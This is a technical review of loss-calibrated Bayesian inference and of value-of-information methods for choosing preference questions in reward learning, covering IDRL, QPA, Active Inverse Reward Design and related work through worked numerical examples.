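Results on larger problems are a little more encouraging. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, extended the variational method to numerical decisions, such as forecasts. When they predicted how often users of the music service Last.fm played different artists, calibration cut the average loss by 1–4% but took roughly ten times as long as ordinary variational inference. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural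 Networks*, adapted the variational method to neural networks by adding a utility term to the usual training loss. When they gave pedestrians and cars a high utility in a street-scene labelling task, the network became more accurate on both without getting worse at the background.

Building the utility into training can also give worse results. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating pneumonia cases as 99 times as important as others. Networks trained with these weights had a weighted loss of 0.805, compared with 0.749 for networks trained without them, whose predictions the researchers adjusted afterwards. The unweighted networks also did better in all six other settings. The researchers attribute this to heavy weights pushing nearly every prediction towards "pneumonia", which leaves little to gain from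 learning to tell the X-rays apart. Cobb and colleagues avoid this kind of weighting, warning that it amounts to an assumption about noise in the data, but the result is still a reason to check whether an ordinary fit followed by a good decision rule would do as well.

### When the utility is the unknown

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the loss, meaning how bad each mistake would be. A system learning human values doesn't know it, because the loss depends on the values the system is trying to learn. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues thought it was probably reasonable to ignore the loss when it is unknown.

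The natural way to avoid this circularity is to treat the reward function r as the uncertain quantity θ. The plant's operator doesn't know the temperature, but does know the loss each action would cause at each temperature. Similarly, a developer with a good simulator can work out the regret of any policy for any reward function a person might have. The developer can then average that regret over the current belief and calibrate to the resulting expected regret.

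For choosing a single policy, this target turns out to require very little of the belief. Because a policy's return is linear in the rewards, its expected return depends only on its visitation frequencies f(s) and the average reward of each state:

expected return of π = Σ f(s) × (average of r(s) under the belief)

Expected regret is the expected return of a system that knew r, minus this quantity. The first term is the same whatever policy the developer picks, so an approximation with the right averages leads to the right policy, even if it badly misrepresents the uncertainty around them. For the food-gathering robot, a standard deviation of 0.1 for the pear would lead to the same policy as one of 100. But with the smaller one, the robot would have no reason to ask about the pear if the walls moved.

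The strength of the calibration is also hard to set. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that adding a constant to every utility leaves the best decision unchanged but weakens the calibration, which disappears as the constant grows. The calibration is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero. The developer can't tell where zero is from comparisons between options, and so has to assume how bad the worst outcome could be.

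### Calibrating to a belief that is wrong

In the earlier example, an action has a 10% chance of being worth −50 and is otherwise worth +1, so the system should do nothing, which is worth 0. Suppose the system started with too optimistic a prior and now believes the chance of −50 is only 1%. It then calculates the action's average value as +0.49 instead of −4.1. Under this belief, the expected regret is 0.50 for acting and 0.99 for doing nothing, so an approximation calibrated to expected regret will preserve the wrong choice.

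Calibration can also make the mistake permanent. Rounding the 1% down to zero doesn't change the choice, so it doesn't count as an error by this measure. Suppose new evidence is 20 times more likely if the action is worth −50 than if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises a 1% chance to 17%, the average falls to −7.6, and the system stops, but a chance that was rounded to zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Ordinary variational inference can also lose a possibility, as it did in the plant example, but its objective counts that as an error. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues explicitly did not address updating a posterior with new observations, which a reward learner has to do after every batch of answers.

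A developer could guard against this by checking how easily the decision would change. Plummer defines a distance to failure, the smallest change in a belief that would make the decision unacceptable. In the example, raising the chance of −50 from 1% to 2% reverses the choice, which is a strong reason not to round that chance away. Plummer also shows how to choose what to preserve by averaging over a range of plausible errors in the belief. But somebody has to specify that range, and if nobody thinks to include a person who hates cherries, averaging won't protect that possibility. The theory also assumes that the relevant sensitivities are known, and Plummer notes that errors in estimating them could change which parts of the belief seem to matter.

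Another option is to leave the belief unchanged and make the correction when deciding. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, object that a calibrated posterior has to be recomputed whenever the utility changes, and call it "conceptually unappealing" to revise a belief for that reason. They instead train a separate network to correct the predictions. On small synthetic problems, this reduced the average loss from decisions made with variational inference from 0.019 to 0.016, but the difference was well within the variation between data sets. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws possibilities from an ordinary approximation and reweights them to correct its bias. This works only if the approximation produces the important possibilities.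 The variational curve in the plant example would produce a temperature above 380° less than once in a quadrillion draws.

Keeping the ordinary belief also helps people avoid misreading the calibrated one. The 2.3% in the table is useful for choosing whether to shut down, but it is not an estimate of the risk. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) similarly concludes that related methods, which update a distribution using a loss, produce a rule for deciding rather than a belief, unless the loss is a log-likelihood.

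### Few applications to reward models

Loss-calibrated inference seems to have been used little or not at all in reward modelling. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) lists applications of the method to sampling methods, Bayesian neural networks and expectation propagation. Recent work on reward models has focused on representing uncertainty in general. For example, *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a common framework for uncertainty-aware reward models, which include Bayesian models and ensembles.

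*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five ways of approximating the belief, partly by their calibration error. In a well-calibrated model, for example, when the model gives a 70% chance that a person will prefer one option, the person prefers it about 70% of the time. A reward model can be well calibrated across thousands of comparisons and still be wrong about the few that determine which policy is best.

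## What an answer about someone's values is worth

To find those few comparisons, a developer can estimate before asking each question how much the answer would improve the decision. This estimate is the expected value of information. For a question q, it is

value of q = Σ P(answer) × (best expected return after that answer) − (best expected return now)

The sum covers every answer the person might give, and P(answer) is the probability the system currently assigns to that answer. The "best expected return" is the highest expected return among the options, given the system's beliefs at that point.

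By this formula, a free answer never has a negative value, because the system could always ignore it. The value is zero if the same option would look best whatever the person said. It is in the same units as the rewards, so the developer can compare it with the cost of asking.

### Two routes and four foods

This example uses the food-gathering robot of Lindner and colleagues, with made-up values and no discounting. Both of its routes pass a cherry, worth 0 or 10. One route then passes an apple, worth 2 or 8, and the other passes corn, which is certainly worth 4. A pear worth 0 or 20 lies behind a wall, out of reach of both routes. Each uncertain food is equally likely to have either value, and its value is independent of the others.

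The cherry adds the same amount to both routes, so we can ignore it. The apple is worth 5 on average and the corn 4, so without asking, the robot takes the apple route and expects 5. If it can first ask what the apple is worth, it takes the apple route when the answer is 8 and the corn route, worth 4, when the answer is 2. The average of 8 and 4 is 6, so the answer is worth 6 − 5 = 1.

Questions about the cherry or the pear are worth nothing, because the robot takes the apple route whatever the answer.

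| Question | Variance | Uncertainty removed | Route if the value is low | Route if the value is high | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 25 | 1 bit | apple | apple | 0 |
| Apple | 9 | 1 bit | corn | apple | 1 |
| Pear | 100 | 1 bit | apple | apple | 0 |

Each of the three questions would remove one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss, so a robot that chose questions by information gain would have no reason to prefer one over another. A robot that asked about the food with the largest variance would ask about the pear. Asking all three questions would remove three bits but improve the choice no more than asking only about the apple.

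The robot could also measure how much an answer tells it about the difference in return between the two routes. This rules out questions about the cherry and the pear, but it can still overrate a question. If the corn were worth 1, the apple's value and the difference between the routes would each still be uncertain by one bit, but the robot would take the apple route whatever the answer.

Comparisons work the same way. The four foods make six pairs, and only the question "apple or corn?" has any value here. Asking whether the person prefers the apple to the cherry, for example, reveals only whether the cherry is worth 0 or 10.

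### Treating the utility function as the unknown

Statisticians and decision analysts developed this measure around 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer, who in 1959 measured the value of information as an expected gain in money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer, who in 1961 used the expected gain in utility. Howard, who wrote a standard 1966 paper on information value, later defined it as the most that someone should pay for the answer. The gain and the price are equal for a robot that cares only about its average return, but they can differ for people who dislike risk.

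In medical applications, the unknown was usually a fact about the patient, such as which disease they had. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the same measure to what the patient wanted. The researchers studied pregnant women deciding whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. The available tests increased the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, but in the researchers' model the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

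The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. The usual question, called a standard gamble, offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. An interviewer normally varies p until the person has no preference, then starts again with the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead started with a probability distribution over utility functions and repeated four steps:

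1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. Estimate its expected regret by sampling possible utility functions from the belief.
3. If the expected regret is below a chosen threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the single question with the highest value and update the belief.

They also proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p for any outcome is one at which two strategies tie. In the food example, suppose the apple could be worth anything from 2 to 8, with all values equally likely. Asking whether it is worth more than 5 removes one bit of uncertainty, but the answer is worth only 0.25. Asking whether it is worth more than 4, the value of the corn, removes only 0.92 bits, but the answer is worth 0.33. An exact rating would be worth no more than that, because the robot only needs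 to know which food is better.

The researchers tested the method on utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. They fitted the starting belief to four fifths of the women and tested it on the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average regret was between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. With the stricter threshold, the program asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average regret fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some recommendations were still bad, with a regret as high as 0.28 under the looser threshold.

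Finding the most valuable question is much harder when there are many options. An online shop with a million products could ask a customer to compare about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, describe a shortcut from earlier work. The system starts with any comparison, finds the best recommendation after each possible answer, and asks the customer to compare those recommendations instead. If customers answer without error, the new comparison is worth at least as much as the old one. Vendrov and colleagues' own method searches over imaginary products, whose features can vary smoothly, and then substitutes the nearest real ones. They acknowledge that information gain is often easier to compute.

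People also struggle to compare options that differ in many ways. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) split a utility function over 26 variables into small overlapping groups. Most questions then concerned only a few variables, and the program could calculate each question's value fast enough for a live interview.

### Looking only one question ahead

All these methods estimate the value of each question as if it were the last one asked. Decision analysts call this a myopic calculation. It can go wrong when two answers are useful only together.

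Suppose one route passes a mango and a fig, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and another passes a melon that is certainly worth 16. The mango and fig are worth 10 together on average, so the robot plans to fetch the melon. If it learns the mango's value, the first route's average becomes either 15 or 5. Both are less than 16, so the robot fetches the melon either way. Asking about the mango is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true of the fig.

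But if the robot asks both questions, there is a one in four chance it learns that both items are worth 10. It then takes the first route and gets 20 instead of 16, so the two answers together raise the expected return from 16 to 17. If each question lowers the return by 0.3, the robot can ask about the mango first and stop if the answer is bad, which lowers the return by 0.45 on average. A robot that looks only one question ahead never asks either, because neither answer alone would raise its expected return and asking would lower it.

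*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a larger example. A person likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the system doesn't know which two. Each neighbouring pair has an option that leads to one or the other with equal probability, and a seventh option leads to a safe outcome with a utility of about 0.75. Even a favourable first answer only narrows the possibilities to two pairs. The best gamble is then worth about 0.73, so the system would still choose the safe option, and the myopic method therefore asks nothing. Yet three error-free answers always identify the right pair, whose gamble is worth about 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, so asking all three would still leave about 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the safe option.

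Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole interview in advance. His formulation treats the person's utility function as a hidden state, each question as an action with a penalty, and the final decision as the action that ends the process. It also allows for wrong answers. Exact planning is intractable, so he approximated the value of continuing from each possible belief. The approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

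*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) describes a simpler method. If no single question is worth asking, the system ranks the questions by their individual net value, then evaluates the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these bundles is worth asking, the system asks the first question and recalculates. This would find the mango and the fig if they were the only questions available. But with a hundred useless and equally burdensome questions added, all the questions would tie, and the ranking would not help find the right pair.

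Myopic methods may still be good enough in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. A developer can also check how much value a myopic method might miss by calculating the expected regret of the current choice. This equals the value of learning everything at once, so no set of questions can be worth more. In the mango example, the expected regret is 1, so there is something left to learn even though each question on its own has a value of zero. Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule uses expected regret, so the zero values would not make their program stop, but it would have no basis for choosing the next question.

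### Choosing questions without probabilities

Sometimes a developer knows what range a person's values could fall in, but not how likely each value is. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use only the range. An option's maximum regret is the most utility the person could lose by taking it instead of the best option, under any utility function that their answers so far allow. The system picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

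In the original food example, the apple route could lose up to 2, if the apple is worth 2, and the corn route could lose up to 4, if the apple is worth 8. The robot therefore takes the apple route, with a maximum regret of 2. An answer about the apple reduces this to zero, while an answer about the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2. Minimax regret selects the same question as the expected value of information, without using probabilities.

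The two methods can lead to different routes. If only one person in ten values the apple at 8, its average value is 2.6. A robot that maximises expected return then takes the corn route, with an expected regret of 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the apple route. A robot that minimises its maximum regret still takes the apple route, because the possible losses haven't changed.

Minimax regret also needs a rule for judging a question before the answer is known. Wang and Boutilier compared three:

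- **The worst answer.** This rule ranks questions by how much they reduce the maximum regret if the less helpful answer comes back. It can stall. In the mango example, the melon route could lose 4, and learning that the mango is worth 10 leaves that figure unchanged, so the rule gives the mango question no credit.
- **The average over the answers.** If the mango is worth 0, the maximum regret falls from 4 to 0, so the average improvement is 2 and the robot asks. Whenever the maximum regret is above zero, some question has a positive average improvement. But this rule can favour a question whose helpful answer is impossible, and then ask it forever.
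- **The average weighted by probability.** This avoids both problems, and it performed considerably better than the other two in Wang and Boutilier's experiments. But it brings probabilities back into the choice of question, though not into the final decision.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended minimax regret to policies. They describe it as a game in which one player picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function under which that policy loses the most. Unlike averaging, minimax regret gives a guarantee about the worst case.

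The guarantee depends on the range being right. Wang and Boutilier turn every answer into a strict limit, so if someone says by mistake that the apple is worth less than 4, the system permanently rules out 8. Boutilier's earlier method, which allows for errors, would only make 8 less likely.

### When the assumptions fail

The expected value of information is an average over the system's own belief, so an inaccurate belief can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the robot is certain from the start that the apple is worth 5. Asking about the apple then has no expected value, so the robot never asks. If the apple is actually worth 2, the robot takes the wrong route every time and nothing corrects the mistake. The tests on the 51 women show little about how serious this problem is, because the women in each test came from the same sample as those used to set the starting belief. A patient from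 a different population might have values that are almost impossible under that belief. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) also find that when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, information can have a negative value, depending on how the decision-maker handles that uncertainty.

Wrong answers do less harm if the system expects them. If people rate the apple correctly 80% of the time and the robot knows this, the answer is worth 0.4 instead of 1. If they are right two thirds of the time or less, the answer is worth nothing, because even an answer of "2" no longer makes the corn look better. But suppose people are right only 60% of the time and the robot assumes they are always right. Following their answers then gives it an average of 4.8, less than the 5 it would get without asking, so even a free answer makes its decision worse.

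Real errors are more common on some questions than others. Chajewska and colleagues note that different ways of asking produce very different utilities for the same person, and that people are least reliable when they are close to having no preference. Their program's questions moved closer to the point of no preference, and so got harder, as the interview went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point and the third was 0.13 away.

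People may also mean different things by the same word. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, study a system that asks users questions such as whether they would like a more thought-provoking film. The system learns what such words mean from the labels that users attach to films, and treats an answer as weaker evidence when the meaning is less certain. This doesn't help when people answer strategically, as in Boutilier's example of bargaining, where someone may want to hide their preferences.

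An incomplete shortlist of routes also distorts the estimated value of questions. If the planner has overlooked a third route, which passes the apple and the corn but not the cherry, asking about the cherry appears worthless. With that route included, the cherry question is worth 2, twice as much as the apple question, because if the cherry is worth 0, the robot can skip it and collect 9 on average instead of 5. Boutilier's method and Wang and Boutilier's both assume a fixed list of options with known effects, which is reasonable for a few medical tests but less so for a robot with millions of possible policies.

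Finally, an answer's worth is specific to one decision by one person at one time. Boutilier assumes that the person's utility function stays the same throughout the interview, and lists changing preferences as an open challenge. The decision can change too. The pear question has no value while the wall stands, but it would have some if the wall came down. Boutilier considers it straightforward to extend his method to a set of possible decisions, but the developer would have to know those decisions before choosing the questions.

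## Choosing questions by their effect on the policy

Calculating the expected value of information exactly requires finding the best policy again for every possible answer to every possible question. That is manageable when choosing between a few medical tests, but training one policy for a simulated robot can take most of a day, and there may be thousands of questions to compare.

An early shortcut, expected policy divergence, retrained the policy on one guessed answer per question and chose the question whose guessed answer changed the policy most. Lindner and colleagues found that even this took too much computing time in their larger tasks. In smaller ones it led to worse policies than their own method, because a large change to a policy may do little to improve it. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL, 2021), trains only a handful of policies and looks for the question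 that would best help tell which of two is better.

### How IDRL chooses a question

The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution (five by default).
2. Train a policy for each one. Each policy would be roughly the best if its reward function were the true one. Together they form a shortlist.
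3. Run the policies in the simulator to estimate their visitation frequencies. Multiplying these by the uncertain rewards gives an uncertain return for each policy.
4. Find the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
5. Ask the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.
6. Update the distribution with the answer.

When the questions run out, the algorithm trains a final policy on the average reward of each state.

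If the belief about rewards is a bell curve, steps 4 and 5 only require variances. For states whose rewards are independent of each other,

variance of G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s))² × (variance of r(s))

In the food-gathering example without discounting, the robot's two routes visit the cherry equally often and never visit the pear, so the bracket is zero for both. It is 1 for the apple and −1 for the corn. Suppose the variances are 25 for the cherry, 9 for the apple, 4 for the corn and 100 for the pear. The variance of the difference is then 9 + 4 = 13. An exact answer about the apple would reduce it to 4, one about the corn would reduce it to 9, and one about the cherry or the pear would leave it at 13, so the robot asks about the apple.

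Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to learn which policy is best, without regard to returns. That would require a probability for every possible policy. It would also use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good, where picking the wrong one hardly matters.

The shortlist helps with a problem from the previous section, where the robot is uncertain how much better the apple route is than the corn route, but the apple route is always better. Every reward function the robot draws leads to the apple route, so the corn route never reaches the shortlist and the robot has no reason to ask.

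Drawing only a few reward functions can also leave out a policy that matters. If a policy has a 1% chance of being best under the current belief, a shortlist of five has about a 5% chance of including it. Redrawing the shortlist before each of 20 questions raises the chance that the policy appears at least once to about 63%, if the answers don't change that 1%.

### Results in the corridor

The clearest results came from two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant, in a corridor of 13 cells. The true reward was the robot's speed towards a goal cell, so a robot that overshot had to turn back. A simulated expert rated short clips of an exploratory policy that travelled the whole corridor. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, with margins of error of about 1 or less.

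| How the algorithm chose clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Best chance of beating the highest rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 shortlists | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 shortlists | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 shortlists | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 shortlist | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's first questions were about clips near the robot's starting position. As the policy learned to move along the corridor, the questions shifted to clips farther along it. The other methods' questions covered the whole reachable corridor from the beginning.

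In three smaller simulated worlds, IDRL produced better policies than the competing methods, though its reward model usually had a larger average error over all states. Its reward model in the corridor may therefore not have been more accurate overall than theirs.

One of the smaller worlds shows why looking for the highest reward doesn't work either. The agent chooses a path at a fork and then wanders along it at random. One path contains the best state, but the other has a higher average reward. The agent can't stay in the best state, so it should take the path with the higher average.

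IDRL needed about 40 hours of computing in the corridor, compared with two or three for the other methods. Using a single shortlist cut computing time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but led to much higher regret. A developer would accept IDRL's longer computing time only if answers were expensive and computing was cheap.

The corridor also suited IDRL. Lindner and colleagues designed it because the standard walking tasks were too easy for this version of their reward model. In those tasks the reward is proportional to forward speed, so an answer about one place applies everywhere. In the corridor, the reward depends on where the robot is, so the choice of clips matters more.

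On other tasks, IDRL's advantage was smaller or absent. In a driving simulator, it did only slightly better than choosing questions by how much they reveal about the reward. The researchers then combined IDRL with a neural network and a shortlist of three policies, and tested it on eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. On average it learned good policies faster than the alternatives, but it took about 80 hours instead of 20. It was clearly better on a hopping robot and about equal on a two-legged walker. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, random questions did better, even though the researchers had tuned IDRL's settings on that task.

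They suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about. IDRL took some of its clips from the policies on the shortlist, which usually helped but made the results worse on the standard swimming task.

### Asking about what the policy did recently

Two years later, Hu, Li and colleagues proposed a much simpler rule in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method, QPA, picks random pairs of clips from the policy's most recent behaviour, with no shortlist or measure of uncertainty.

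Sophisticated ways of choosing questions often barely beat random choice, and one proposed explanation is that they ask about old behavior. A common approach trains several reward models and asks about the clips on which the models disagree most. Those clips can come from any point in training, so many show things the current policy no longer does. An answer about them might improve the reward model overall without helping the policy with its next step.

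Their first example is a point that has to cross a square map from one corner to the other. The learner gets eight comparisons between clips of five steps each. Choosing clips at random or by disagreement mostly produced clips from places the current policy didn't visit. The policy learned considerably faster when the comparisons used recent clips. The learned reward function differed from the true one, the negative distance to the goal, but it discouraged detours more strongly.

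Hu and colleagues then compared QPA with two existing methods, PEBBLE and SURF, which both chose questions by how much three reward models disagreed. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking (60) | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking (150) | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
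| Cheetah robot, running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running (1,000) | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid robot, standing (10,000) | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 combinations of task and budget. But each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. In a door-unlocking task, QPA succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 74%, with standard deviations of about 38 percentage points.

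Besides choosing questions differently, QPA drew half of the policy's training experience from recent behaviour and cut each answered comparison into 20 shorter ones. To isolate the effect of question choice, the researchers added only that change to PEBBLE. Returns still rose considerably on three tasks, so the choice of questions explains at least part of the gain.

In one small test with real people, two people gave 100 answers about the running cheetah. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The human answers also produced more natural running than the programmed ones. The programmed answers depended only on forward speed, so they ranked a robot that was lying down but sliding forward above one that was standing still.

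### The loss from asking more widely

Hu and colleagues also tried taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the robot's whole history, hoping to find behaviour with a higher reward. Performance on the walking and running tasks got worse. They argue that this method finds good behaviour only by chance and uses up answers that could have improved the current policy.

This is good evidence against asking about old clips at random. It is weaker evidence against deliberately asking about a wide range of behaviour, because most of the older clips came from less trained policies. IDRL also selects questions about behaviour outside the current policy, but only when the answers could affect a choice between policies that might be best.

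The researchers support their rule with an error bound. If the estimated rewards are wrong by ε on average over the states and actions of the current policy, the estimated value of that policy is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ), plus any error in calculating the value from the rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated value.

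The bound describes how well the system can judge its current policy. To know whether another policy would be better, the system also needs to know the rewards in the states that policy would reach.

### The advice not to harm people

The paper on QPA opens with a drawing of a robot called Bob trying to pick up blocks. The overseer is asked about some other behaviour and advises Bob not to harm humans. Bob still doesn't know how to pick up a block, so the drawing presents the question as a wasted opportunity.

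If every way of grasping that Bob might use keeps well away from people, the advice has no value for this task. But suppose Bob could use either a slow reach or a quick one that passes close to someone's face. The quick reach is worth 1 more than the slow one if the person doesn't mind, and 20 less if they do. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that they mind. The quick reach is then worth 1.1 less on average, so without asking, Bob uses the slow one. Asking would be worth 0.9, because nine times out of ten the answer would allow the quick reach.

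IDRL can find this question, because each reach is best under some plausible reward function. QPA would probably miss it while Bob used only the slow reach, because there would be no recent clips of the quick one. If Bob had started with the quick reach, QPA could ask about it, but only after Bob had moved its arm past someone's face. That is harmless in a simulator but might do harm with a physical robot.

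The experiments can't show whether such advice is a waste. The benchmark tasks had no people in them to harm, and the programmed answers were based only on the task's score. The results therefore show how quickly a robot learns a task, but not what it might lose by not hearing about other people's safety. Advice about harming people would also still apply if Bob moved to another job, while advice about gripping blocks might not.

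### Learning the whole reward function

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, deliberately asked questions that did not affect the current decision. In their example, Alice is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant buys one the next time.

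Alice has already found the best flight, so an assistant that only had to get the first purchase right would have no more questions for her. Under Active Inverse Reward Design, the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one leading to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She doesn't want to buy either flight, but when she chooses the second reward function, the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than the $2 difference in price.

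The method assumes that people tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the situation in front of them:

P(choosing w) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w leads to)

A larger β means the person chooses more reliably. The method uses Bayes' rule to treat each choice as evidence about the true reward function. To pick the next question, it calculates how uncertain the answer is now and subtracts how uncertain the answer would still be if the true reward function were known. The subtraction keeps the method from picking questions that Alice would answer almost at random.

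Mindermann and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The system asked 20 questions in one environment and then acted in 100 new ones with the same true reward function. Choosing questions for the information they would provide led to much lower regret in the new environments than choosing them at random, and the system often recovered the true reward function completely. However, a simulated person gave all the answers. The method also can't learn about anything absent from the first environment. If the first list had included no overnight flights, the system could not have learned what Alice thought of them, whatever it asked.

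These results don't conflict with IDRL's because Lindner and colleagues measured regret in the environment where the system had asked its questions, while Mindermann and colleagues measured it in new ones. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments.

### Newer tests on simulated robots

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) criticise QPA's narrow focus in *PB²*. They argue that a single policy produces increasingly similar clips, which people find hard to compare. The reward model never learns about better behaviour elsewhere, so the policy can get stuck with a mediocre solution.

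Their alternative trains several policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward. The others also get a bonus for behaving differently from each other, but only while their predicted return stays above a set fraction of the first policy's. People then compare clips from different policies. In simulated tests, this method found solutions that training a single policy missed, and it worked much better when raters were inconsistent about similar clips.

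Asking about a wider range of behaviour therefore helped when that behaviour still seemed good. This fits the losses in the earlier QPA experiment, where the wider questions came from old behaviour of any quality.

Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward model from a group of neural networks, much as IDRL draws a different reward function for each policy. The networks were so similar that the policies behaved alike, and the results were about as good as QPA's. A shortlist of policies will have little variety if the reward functions behind it are nearly the same. However, Driss and colleagues did not test IDRL's neural version, which represents its belief about the reward differently.

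Sometimes the learner can't try new policies at all and has only a fixed set of recordings. For this case, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models and use each to estimate the value of every recorded run. They then ask about the two runs whose difference in value the models disagree on most:

disagreement = |(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Here V₁(A) is the first model's value for run A. Suppose the first model gives run A a value of 9 and run B a value of 7, while the second gives A 6 and B 8. The first model scores A higher by 2 and the second scores B higher by 2, so the disagreement is 4. If the first model instead gives A 15 and B 14, and the second gives A 5 and B 4, their values for each run differ by 10, but both score A higher by 1. The disagreement is then zero, and a comparison would not help.

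Yang and colleagues got strong results on robotic manipulation tasks with as few as ten comparisons. Their method and IDRL are both designed to gather information about differences in return, although Yang and colleagues say theirs differs by gathering information about the best policy instead of the reward function. Some of the improvement also came from a lower discount factor where the estimates were uncertain, which makes the policy more cautious.

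The choice of clips may matter less than their length. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several people with conflicting preferences, normally picks clips at random. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave only a modest improvement. Showing people longer clips helped significantly more.

### Language models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons of responses that the current model has just written. This practice already applies QPA's main remedy, which may explain why more sophisticated ways of choosing comparisons sometimes add little.

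*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of selecting training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One selected at random. The other first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the widest predicted gap in quality. Compared with random selection, this second method did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each round took about 20 times as long.

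Active selection did help in one fragile case, training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some of the runs with random selection collapsed, and average scores on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges. The scores hardly changed with active selection. The study covered only one active method and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out better active methods.

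*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses the model generates for comparison, to address the mismatch between fitting people's answers and improving the policy. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring the better response levels off as the reward gap between two responses grows. A small error in the gap therefore affects the fit only about 18% as much when the predicted gap is 3 as when the pair is evenly matched, even though both errors can matter equally to the policy.

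PILAF compensates by producing more pairs with wide gaps. For some comparisons, it draws one response from a version of the model pushed further towards what it already favours, and the other from a version pushed the opposite way. In the theoretical version, a pair with a gap of 3 becomes about 5.5 times as common relative to an even pair, which cancels the effect. Feng and colleagues proved that fitting the answers then moves the model in nearly the direction that would most improve the true objective. They also tested PILAF on a model with 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human raters. It cut labelling and computing costs by over 40% when they collected comparisons in rounds.

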